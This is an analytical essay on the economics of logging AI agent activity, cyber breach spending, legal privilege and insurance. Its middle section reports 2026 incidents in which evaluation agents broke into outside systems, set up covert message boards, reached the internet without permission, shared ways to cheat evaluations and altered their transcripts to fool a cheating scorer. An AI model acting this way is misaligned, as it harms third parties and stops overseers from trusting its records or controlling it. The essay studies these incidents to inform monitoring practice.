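These sources suggest that many firms invest little in tracing. But firms underinvest only if the missing records would be worth their cost to society. In the base example, the firm keeps no records whether the yearly chance of an incident is 1% or 2%, and this leaves society worse off only at 2%. A survey or code scan would give the same result in both cases.

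Telling them apart would require knowing the incident rate, the losses with and without records, and the full cost of the records. Of these, the studies above measure only parts of the cost.

The timing tests weaken the excuse that good records slow agents down too much. They also make it harder to explain why firms would underinvest. If good records cost as little as a delay of a few milliseconds suggests, firms should buy them for their own benefit. At a 2% chance of an incident, the firm in the base example would pay up to $60,000 a year for them. Perhaps staff time, outages and privacy risks make the true cost much higher, in which case some firms may be right to go without. Or perhaps firms expect little private gain because the records could help someone sue them, in which case they probably keep fewer records than would be best for society. It may also be that nobody in the firm has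 done the calculation.

Splunk's finding about unclear ownership fits the third explanation. If no team has the job or the budget, a firm may record less than is in its own interest. Managers could fix that by putting someone in charge, without any subsidy or change in the law.

The case that firms underinvest is strongest for a few log fields that take up little space, such as approvals and a separate identity for each agent. If the Alliance's figures are even roughly right, many firms don't give each agent a separate identity. A more useful survey would ask each firm about the last agent action that someone disputed, which fact the firm could not establish, and what it would have cost to record that fact.

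## What AI companies found in their own records after the incidents of 2026

In surveys, firms estimate how well they could investigate an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic had to investigate real ones in the summer of 2026, when both discovered that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers. The break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a company has a model attack practice targets to measure how dangerous the model is. Both companies published accounts of what their records contained and when anyone looked at them.

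### OpenAI, April to July

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI dates the first trace to April 20, when an agent wrote a file to a server that agents were supposed to use only for fetching software. On May 12, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26, agents were also using it to reach the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some of this internet access.

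On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation called ExploitGym and saw that its agents were using a server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and let the evaluations resume on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier.

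Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the evaluation. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

Hugging Face didn't know who the intruder was either. It had reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it had also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without learning which model was behind them. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. Staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the same account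 and the name of OpenAI's server. These details connected the two investigations on July 20, and OpenAI announced its role the following day.

OpenAI already had programs that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective review. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the staff had correctly worked out what the agents were doing but let them continue.

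### What outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behavior. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They describe the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR estimates that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of what agents did on the board during the week of the attack.

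Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' virtual machines had been reset. The transcripts also did not show when individual actions happened, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times with the staff time and computing power available. METR therefore estimated the times and checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact time.

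Agents had also falsified parts of the record. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts contained these substitutions. The ones METR found were all small tests and easy to spot, but METR acknowledges that a successful cover-up might have left no trace.

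In Arlen and Kraakman's example, brokers behave better when their firm tapes their calls. The AI agents expected someone to check their records and tried to alter them. A firm should therefore keep its agents' logs where the agents can't change them. By July 19, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to the systems that stored their messages, but OpenAI didn't copy the messages until July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had edited the messages but can't rule it out.

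METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyze the transcripts, or roughly $300 per transcript. Most were too long for people to read in full, so METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that METR sometimes took a while to notice. The way OpenAI selected the transcripts also affected the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR revised its findings substantially after OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen by whether the agent had used the message board.

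### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day, it had found three incidents, as it explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model attacked real organizations as if they were part of the exercise.

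The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, and finding it took about a day. Anthropic could reach two of the three affected organizations at first, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that it and the outside company that built the tests could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, reports that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

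In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It had relied on an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed one set of transcripts. Staff found the set while gathering material for a separate METR investigation. The first search would have been much easier if each transcript had a field that reliably showed whether the machine could reach the internet. The records included the model's instructions, but these wrongly said there was no access.

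Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the method works, but four cases are a small test. At METR's cost per transcript, reading 9.2 million would have cost about $2.8 billion, so Anthropic's transcripts must have been much shorter on average or Claude must have read them much less closely.

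Even with complete transcripts, Anthropic initially misjudged why its models had acted as they did. In July, it said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. By then it had rerun the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and concluded that their reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. In reruns of the most serious case, stronger evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior until that evidence was unambiguous.

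### One company's disclosure as a benefit to others

Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's announcement. The organizations that Anthropic's models had attacked therefore learned of the attacks partly because of that announcement. OpenAI had no financial reason to count this external benefit when deciding whether to disclose. Anthropic also encouraged other AI companies to search their records.

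The search also fits the prediction that a firm revises its estimate of its own risk when a similar firm has an incident. Anthropic's models differed from OpenAI's, but Anthropic ran similar tests and had also relied on isolation to keep them safe.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about another case. Its agents spent about two months using a little-visited German wiki to share ways of cheating on evaluations, and made more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published a story. Independent researchers had reconstructed the case from the wiki's records, in which about half the agents' account names referred to OpenAI. The editing stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, so the researchers inferred that its staff had discovered the activity and shut the agents down.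 OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity.

SiliconANGLE quotes OpenAI as saying it had historically treated misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) "largely as a research question". OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, and so disclosed it much faster. Liability may have mattered too. Hugging Face was already investigating and might have identified OpenAI anyway, but there may have been nobody outside OpenAI looking into the wiki when OpenAI's agents stopped. If so, disclosing the break-in would have added little to OpenAI's liability, as Pouliot's argument about large food scares suggests. Two cases from one company aren't enough to separate these explanations.

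### Whether the evidence was there and unread

The cases can be compared using the four parts of tracing: capturing, keeping, linking and reading.

| Case | Captured and kept | Linked | Read in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, warning signs from May to early July | Largely | No, staff did not connect the separate sightings | Partly, but staff did not stop the run |
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | Nearly all | Only once the two companies compared evidence | No |
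| Anthropic, first three incidents | Yes | Transcripts did not reliably show network access | No |
| Anthropic, incident from January | Yes | Same problem, which also hid it from the first search | No |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Yes, by the wiki | By outside researchers | Not known |

Anthropic's cases fit the idea that the companies had the evidence but hadn't read it. OpenAI's fit only partly, because its staff read some of the evidence in May and June, but nobody connected the sightings or decided that they justified stopping the evaluation. More logging would not have solved that problem, and more reading might not have either unless the readers had clear instructions about when to stop a run.

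Evidence also exists less often than these cases suggest, because a company that searches its transcripts can find only the incidents they captured. If an agent did harm and left no record, the search would miss it and the company would publish nothing about it. The Hugging Face case is a fairer test because the victim discovered the incident independently. OpenAI's records did contain most of what had happened, but this is only one case.

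AI developers also have unusually good reasons to keep transcripts, since they use them to score and improve their models. That need led them to keep the raw history of what the agents did, but not to timestamp each action or maintain a reliable field for network access. This matches the earlier argument that firms will capture what their engineers need and may neglect what an investigator needs. A retailer with a customer-service agent has less use for full transcripts and may have thrown them away.

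Leaving records unread can be reasonable when the risk is low. Suppose the firm in the base example already keeps full records, so an incident costs it 2 million and outsiders 4 million. Suppose also that reading the logs every day would prevent half of all incidents. If the chance of an incident is 2% a year, daily reading would be worth 20,000 a year to the firm and 40,000 to outsiders. The total of 60,000 is less than the 73,000 a year estimated earlier for reviewing false alarms, so daily reading would not be worthwhile even for society as a whole. At 8%, it would be worth 80,000 a year to the firm alone, which is more than the cost of review. Reading the logs only after an incident is much cheaper, since even a bill of $400,000 like METR's averages 8,000 a year at a 2% chance.

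OpenAI's decision not to run its monitors is harder to defend this way. The company was asking very capable models to attack computer systems with some safeguards switched off, and its staff had already seen agents get onto the internet without permission, so the chance of an incident was probably far above 2%. Reading the records after the event also came too late to limit much of the damage, because several weeks passed between the first alert and the shutdown.

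### What the companies changed and paid for

Most of the changes concern reading records and acting on them. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also setting out which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. This addresses what went wrong on June 27 more directly than extra logging would. OpenAI is also adding sensors to its machines, which should improve the recording of activity.

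OpenAI paused part of its training, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. It described the cost and delay as significant but gave no figure. OpenAI took these steps partly in response to the incident and partly to prepare for a more capable model, Astra.

Anthropic built a program that blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents, and asked outside testers to continuously monitor any models they test with reduced safeguards. It paused its outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

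When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, the real-time monitors reliably caught the behavior. But monitors that read an agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Spending more on reviewing agents' reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a firm will detect the problem.

Anthropic had also put substantial effort into security before it knew of any of these incidents. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. This suggests that companies don't always wait for something to go wrong before they act. But in this effort Anthropic overlooked evaluations, where the incidents took place, and it fixed that gap only after it found the incidents.

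### What the case reports leave out

OpenAI decided which questions METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from its report. METR says the report acknowledges any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR's remit ran only from June 26 to July 13 and excluded the May sightings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. The claims about what OpenAI's staff knew and when therefore come from OpenAI alone. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted by Nolan, argues that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and have to be careful not to lose it.

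METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this influenced their drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Anthropic gave METR broader terms for its own investigation, with an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

OpenAI had not finished its wider review of past agent activity by September. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it was still notifying parties that its models had affected in less significant ways. That month it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary and OpenAI chooses what to report, so readers can't infer the number of incidents from the number of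 reports.

These accounts also don't show how often companies without incidents keep good records. A company that read its logs and stopped its agents in May would have had no break-in to explain and might have published nothing. Finding out how common such companies are would require checking records at firms where nothing went wrong. The outside audits agreed with the White House might begin to do this.

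## Studies of cybersecurity spending before and after breaches

Firms have not used agents long enough to show how spending on records changes over many years and incidents, but cybersecurity has a longer history. Leyden (2025), writing for the security news site CSO Online, calls it long-held conventional wisdom that organizations commit to more security only after a breach. An argument for intervention based on this pattern makes three claims: firms spend more after a breach, they spent too little before it, and they did so because much of the loss falls on others. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the other two.

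### What firms change after a breach

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*. They matched each of 102 American organizations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with an organization of similar size in the same industry that had not disclosed one. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. A commercial database of installed technology showed which security products each organization had in 2018 and 2022. If the attacked organizations added more products than the others, the difference is an estimate of the attacks' effect.

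| Average coverage | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 | Extra increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security functions, out of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Product categories, out of 12 | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Core categories, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The attacked organizations also added about 1.5 more products in total than the others, but that difference could be due to chance. One of the four core categories is software that collects and searches security logs, so the attacked organizations may be buying better records as well as better protection, but Hajizada and colleagues do not report the four categories separately.

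The effect is fairly modest. Organizations that weren't attacked also added about 0.4 of a function, so nearly half of the attacked group's increase would probably have happened anyway. The study covers only two dates, so it can't show whether the response had begun to fade by 2022, the way flood insurance purchases faded in Gallagher's research. It also counts products rather than dollars, and a firm may own a log search tool without using it.

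Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, compared American public companies that had cyber incidents (338 incidents in all) with matched companies, using quarterly accounts from a year before each incident to a year after. Operating and capital spending rose after an incident and stayed higher, while earnings fell. Companies that lost data borrowed and invested more, but ransomware victims made no comparable change to their finances.

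The two studies are compatible. The attacked companies in the second had average assets of about $27 billion, so a few new security subscriptions would hardly show in their accounts. For the same reason, the overall rise in operating spending is a poor measure of security budgets, and it also includes cleanup costs and probably lawyers' fees.

In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) found that breached firms recruited more cybersecurity staff, but also more lawyers and public relations staff. Firms under heavy public scrutiny shifted their hiring towards cybersecurity. Two firms with the same breach might therefore respond differently because the press covered only one of them, which is hard to explain if firms are only learning about their own risk.

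Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, offer a way to interpret such changes. In their model, a fully informed firm has already chosen the right exposure to cyber risk, so a successful attack gives it no reason to change its policies unless it is short of money or the attack has lasting effects of its own. In the 2018 working version, however, they report that attacked firms strengthened their risk management, cut the bonus share of the chief executive's pay and gave managers less incentive to take risks. They conclude that boards came to see their firms as more exposed than they had thought.

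The firm in the base example makes the same kind of revision after an incident, but it was not necessarily wrong before. The working version does contain one sign of earlier neglect, since attacks were more likely at firms whose boards paid less attention to risk management. However, those firms may have differed from others in ways that also attracted attackers.

There is less evidence on firms that only saw a breach happen elsewhere. According to *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings*, companies similar to an attacked firm in industry and location increased their cash reserves, as attacked firms did. This precaution protects the company rather than its customers. Hackers can attack a company from anywhere, so if nearby companies react more than distant ones in the same industry, that would suggest vividness matters, as it did for managers near hurricanes in Dessaint and Matray's study.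 Hajizada and colleagues did not test whether an attack changed what competitors bought.

Many firms also don't plan to spend more on security after their own breach. Leyden reports that in IBM's yearly survey, 49% of breached organizations planned to invest more in security in 2025, down from 63% the year before. The survey measured plans rather than actual spending, and some of the organizations that planned no increase may have correctly judged that they already spent enough. The studies are good evidence that many firms do more after a breach, but they reveal little about whether those firms had been doing too little before it.

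### Whether acting earlier works better

Showing that firms spent too little requires showing that more spending before a breach would have been worth its cost. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, tried to do this for 2,386 American healthcare organizations between 2005 and 2009. They classed investments made before a breach as proactive and those made afterwards as reactive. They then used a Cox model, which estimates how an organization's characteristics affect its failure rate over time.

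Organizations that invested proactively had lower failure rates. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* adds that they had smaller breaches and lower notification costs, and that proactive investment helped more against outsiders than against internal failures. Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, concludes that hospitals that invest early spend less on security and protect their patients better. If he is right, a hospital that waits harms itself, and its spending was wrong even without counting the costs to others.

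Johnson also presents the opposing case, in which a hospital first observes where attacks come from and then directs its spending accordingly. This resembles Gordon and colleagues' argument for waiting.

Comparing hospitals that invested before a breach with those that invested after one probably overstates the benefit of acting early. Only hospitals that have had a breach can be in the second group, so it contains more hospitals that were vulnerable to begin with. Hospitals that invest early may also be better run. That could explain why voluntary investments were associated with better results than those made under outside pressure. Another possible explanation is that hospitals under pressure concentrate on satisfying the rule instead of studying their own threats.

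Kwon and Johnson's work is unusual because it bears on how one organization's security affects others. They found larger effects when they examined whole states than single organizations, and took this as a sign that one hospital's security helps others. But hospitals in the same state also share laws, suppliers and staff, which could produce a similar pattern. Even if the benefit to neighbours is real, the finding doesn't show how much more each hospital would have spent if it had counted that benefit.

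Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023) address the problem of timing more directly in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used a mandatory Israeli government survey to study 993 firms that knew of official security guidance from June 2017. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents, presumably because many had taken the precautions after an attack or because they were attractive targets.

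The researchers therefore needed a factor that had led some firms to take precautions before the surveyed incidents, which happened in 2019 or later. They used whether a firm had fully implemented the 2017 guidance, and found that precautions reduced incidents. For the riskiest firms, taking all six basic measures, such as two-factor login and prompt updates, cut the yearly chance of having to deal with an incident from 80% to 42%. Only 37% of firms in the sample had all six.

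A firm that implements more than 140 pages of guidance is probably careful in other ways too, which may explain some of the reduction. The survey also counts failed attempts as incidents, and only about a tenth of firms that had handled an incident reported any harm. If that share applied to the riskiest firms, whether or not they had the six measures, the measures would prevent about four harmful incidents a year for every hundred firms. Whether the other 63% of firms were underspending depends on how costly those incidents are.

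### What a typical incident costs the firm

Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, analyzed about 12,000 incidents in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), using data from Advisen, a company that collects loss data for insurers. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), a typical incident cost the firm about $200,000, roughly what it spent on information security in a year and less than 0.4% of its annual revenue. For comparison, Romanosky told eWEEK that retailers lose 1.3% of revenue to theft and other missing stock, and that online fraud costs 0.9%. The gap is larger over time, because a shop loses stock every year but may go many years without a breach.

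Romanosky suggested that costs this low help explain why firms do not invest more in security. Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, agrees that it often makes business sense to underspend and pay for the breaches. He treats this as a market failure because the figures leave out what outsiders lose. His argument is plausible, but Romanosky's data don't include outsiders' losses, so they can't show that counting those losses would justify more spending.

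The figures are also uncertain for firms. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), notes that only 921 of the 12,000 incidents had cost data, and those 921 were not a random sample. The median cost was $170,000 for data breaches and $250,000 for all incidents, but the mean was $7.84 million because a few losses were very large. Out-of-pocket costs can also exclude damage to a firm's reputation. Kamiya and colleagues found that when attackers took personal financial information, shareholders lost much more than the attack cost the firm directly.

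More recent figures also show many small losses and a few very large ones. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 American insurance claims with recorded losses, for incidents from 2019 to 2025. Half of the losses exceeded $83,000, 10% exceeded $920,000, and 2.5% exceeded $5 million. The median rose by about 80% between 2019 and 2024, while consumer prices rose by about 23%. Verizon treats these figures as a minimum because they leave out uninsured losses and damage to reputation. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), which uses the successor to Romanosky's data, reports that costs have risen eightfold as a share of revenue over about 15 years. A firm that relied on Romanosky's 0.4% figure today could badly underestimate its risk.

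In the base example, records cut the firm's own loss by 60%. For an incident at Verizon's median loss, that would save the firm about $50,000. At a 2% yearly chance of an incident, records would be worth $1,000 a year, compared with a cost of $150,000. Even at Romanosky's mean loss, they would be worth only about $94,000 a year. If agent incidents resemble cyber incidents, almost all of the private value of records comes from rare disasters, which firms have the least experience of.

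The same applies to the Israeli firms. Verizon's median loss for large companies is about $283,000. If a hundred firms prevented four such losses a year, each would save an average of about $11,000 a year. Password rules and software updates might cost less than that, but an extensive security program would cost more.

More money might not have prevented many of these losses. CISA notes that attackers often use old, well-known weaknesses, and that the problem after an incident is as likely to be that a firm spent enough money poorly as that it spent too little. In an example involving agents, OpenAI decided to let an evaluation continue after the June 2026 alert.

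### The logs Microsoft sold as an extra

Most of the studies above concern protection, but an intrusion into Microsoft's email service provides evidence about logs. In May 2023, hackers working for the Chinese government began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge the tokens that give access to a mailbox. They entered accounts at 22 organizations, according to TechTarget (2024), and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department, according to CIO Dive.

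The State Department discovered the intrusion in June and told Microsoft, which had not noticed it. The department paid for a more expensive tier of the service that logged when someone accessed a message, and its security staff had written a rule to flag unusual access. Many customers on cheaper tiers did not have that log. In an advisory that July, US officials wrote that they knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion.

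The case is an unusually clear example of an external benefit. The State Department bought the log for its own security, and its discovery of the intrusion allowed Microsoft to shut the hackers out of every affected organization. In Varian's terms, detecting the intrusion was a best-shot problem, since one customer with the right log was enough. But each of the other organizations needed its own log to find out which of its messages the hackers had read.

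External benefits only partly explain the missing logs. Microsoft had built the log and was charging for it. A seller that sets a price above the cost of serving one more customer will leave some customers without a product they value at more than that cost, even if nobody else benefits from the product. About a week after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft announced that it would include more of these logs in its standard service at no extra charge and keep standard logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. That suggests the extra cost was manageable, although Microsoft was also under government pressure and wanted to repair its reputation.

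Some of Microsoft's customers paid for better records, unlike the buyers in Burnat and Davidson's model. The incident then led Microsoft to raise the minimum level of records that all customers received.

Microsoft's own records also had a gap, and it never established how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023, it said they had probably obtained it through a file created when a system crashed, but that it had no logs showing the theft because of its retention policies. The following March, it acknowledged that it had not found a crash file containing the key. Even with its vast technical resources, Microsoft could not recreate the logs it needed to explain one of its worst security failures.

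The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the Department of Homeland Security, published its findings on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack in April 2024. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The Board also found that Microsoft's culture gave security investment low priority, according to CIO Dive.

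The Board's review is stronger evidence of inadequate effort before the breach than a correlation across hundreds of firms, because it examined individual decisions. But the Board had the benefit of hindsight, which makes earlier choices look worse. It called for an overhaul particularly because so many customers depend on Microsoft. By that standard, a company should take account of what its customers could lose. Microsoft may still have been spending about the right amount for its shareholders, and the Board did not try to calculate that amount.

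### Why lawyers limit written reports

After a breach, a firm usually hires forensic investigators to work out what happened. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, show how fear of lawsuits affects this work. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and work product immunity protects material prepared for a lawsuit. To get these protections, many firms first call a lawyer, who hires and directs the investigators.

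Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often restrict investigators' direct contact with the client's staff, limit who may see the findings and tell investigators not to recommend improvements. Some ask for no written report. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) explains that controlling what investigators write down keeps damaging information from opponents even if a court later rejects the claim of privilege.

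Lawyers have reason to worry that a court will make a firm disclose its breach report. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over the forensic report on a breach from the previous year. The investigators had worked under a contract that predated the breach, and the bank had shared the report with dozens of employees and several regulators. Both facts weakened the bank's argument that the report was prepared for a lawsuit. But firms also share such reports widely to get their staff to fix the problem.

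In the base example, a firm can gain by avoiding a written report after an incident. Suppose the firm kept full records, so outsiders lost $4 million. A report would cost $100,000 and raise the chance of liability from 50% to 70%, adding $800,000 to expected damages. A repeat would cost the firm $4.8 million, including damages, so the firm gains from the report only if it lowers the chance of a repeat by at least about 19 percentage points. Society would lose $6 million from a repeat, so it gains if the report lowers the chance by 2 points. If the reduction is between those two figures, a lawyer who advises against the report serves the client's interest but makes others less safe.

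This cause of underinvestment differs from the one Schneier describes, and larger damages could make it worse, as in Arlen and Kraakman's example of the brokers.

The interviews show that lawyers limit reports and why, but not how often this leads to another breach. Investigators also have some reason to complain, since lawyers have restricted their work. A year earlier, in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (2022), Schwarcz and colleagues still considered it unclear how much the pursuit of privilege changed investigations.

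Privilege generally does not protect logs that a firm created in the ordinary course of business, even if its lawyer later reads them. A firm that fears what its logs contain therefore has to record less or delete sooner, before an incident happens. It is harder to establish whether firms do this than how they handle reports, but there is some indication that they do something similar with other documents. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* notes that lawyers also influence routine risk assessments, so that no written record exists for an opponent to find.

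### Outside attackers and a firm's own agents

Most of these studies concern criminals or spies who break into a firm. The Israeli survey explicitly excluded accidents, so the agent that emailed a customer's details to the wrong person would not have counted as an incident. The agent incident most like these break-ins is the attack on Hugging Face. For the victim, it was like any other intrusion, except that the intruder was another company's software.

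Firms should gain more from studying an agent's mistakes than from studying a hack, because an ordinary fault in an agent doesn't adapt to a repair the way an attacker does. If a firm closes one route into its network, hackers may look for another or move on to a weaker company. A firm that finds out why its agent misdirected an email can often fix the cause for good, and can test the repair by running the agent again under similar conditions. This makes good records more valuable. It also makes Kwon and Johnson's finding about reactive spending a poor guide to how well a firm can do by repairing its agent after a first incident.

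Firms may also be less likely to learn of incidents involving agents than of cybersecurity breaches. Ransomware criminals announce themselves because they want payment, and stolen data may turn up for sale. Nobody has a similar reason to report an agent that gives a few customers the wrong refund. Hajizada and colleagues could study only attacks that organizations had disclosed, and a similar study of agents would probably miss a larger share of incidents. Cybersecurity researchers can also look up which products a firm has installed, but no comparable database shows which firms record their agents' approvals.

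The comparison works better for the distribution of losses and the role of vendors. An agent with access to a large customer database could cause many small losses and, very occasionally, a disastrous one, a pattern similar to that in the insurance claims Verizon studied. A deployer also depends on its model provider for some of its records, as the State Department depended on Microsoft. After an incident, the deployer could find that the log it needs was available only on a more expensive plan.

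Fear of lawsuits may be a bigger obstacle to tracing agents than to ordinary security. The logs of a break-in mainly show what a criminal did to the firm, so the firm can present itself as a victim, even if it was careless. An agent's logs show what the firm's own software did with permissions the firm gave it. More deployers may therefore be in the position of the careless firm in the earlier example, which had the least to gain from keeping records.

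## Insurance as a reason to keep records

When a firm insures itself against its agent's mistakes, the insurer takes on some of the loss and so has good reason to ask about records. It can examine them before selling the policy to judge the risk, during the policy to check that the firm is still taking care, and after an incident to decide whether it owes anything. If the insurer charges less to firms with good records, those firms save money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

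### What an insurer would pay for records

The firm in the base example has a 2% chance of an incident each year. With liability included, an incident costs it 7 million without records and 4.8 million with them. An insurer that covered the whole loss and only broke even would charge 140,000 a year without records and 96,000 with them. The insurer can offer this 44,000 discount only if it can see whether the firm keeps records. Otherwise it has to charge the same either way, and the firm gains nothing by recording.

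That is what records would have saved the firm without insurance. An insurer that can observe records can remove the moral hazard that insurance creates, but this only restores the incentive the firm would have had uninsured. Records still cost 150,000. The other 136,000 of their yearly benefit goes to outsiders, and the insurer pays for outsiders' losses only when the firm is liable.

The insurer's incentive also depends on what the policy covers. An insurer that covers only the firm's own losses would save 60,000 a year if the firm kept records. One that covers only liability would expect to pay 56,000 a year instead of 40,000, because records make lawsuits more likely to succeed. That insurer would have a reason to charge the firm more for keeping records.

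An insurer could instead refuse to cover firms without records. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that business customers routinely refuse to work with uninsured suppliers, so this could be a strong threat. But the firm in the example would pay 246,000 in total to meet the requirement, 96,000 for cover and 150,000 for records. It would rather pay a less demanding insurer 140,000, so the requirement works only if no competing insurer will cover firms without records.

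*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in cyber insurance, where underwriters lose the power to insist on precautions when insurers compete hard for customers. Trout and his colleagues want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, and oversight bodies to press for common minimum requirements. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines a safety standard for agents with audits and insurance. AIUC would benefit if the market grew as the report proposes, and the report discloses his employment. Many of his co-authors work for insurers, brokers or AI companies.

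### Pricing from an agent's logs

Insurers usually price a risk from past claims, but agents have almost no claims history. Poor records make the problem worse. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Reconstructing what the agent had done and why was not straightforward.

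In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose trace-economic underwriting, which estimates the expected claim from the log of each task. They price tasks instead of products because the same agent can be harmless in a test environment and very costly in a financial one.

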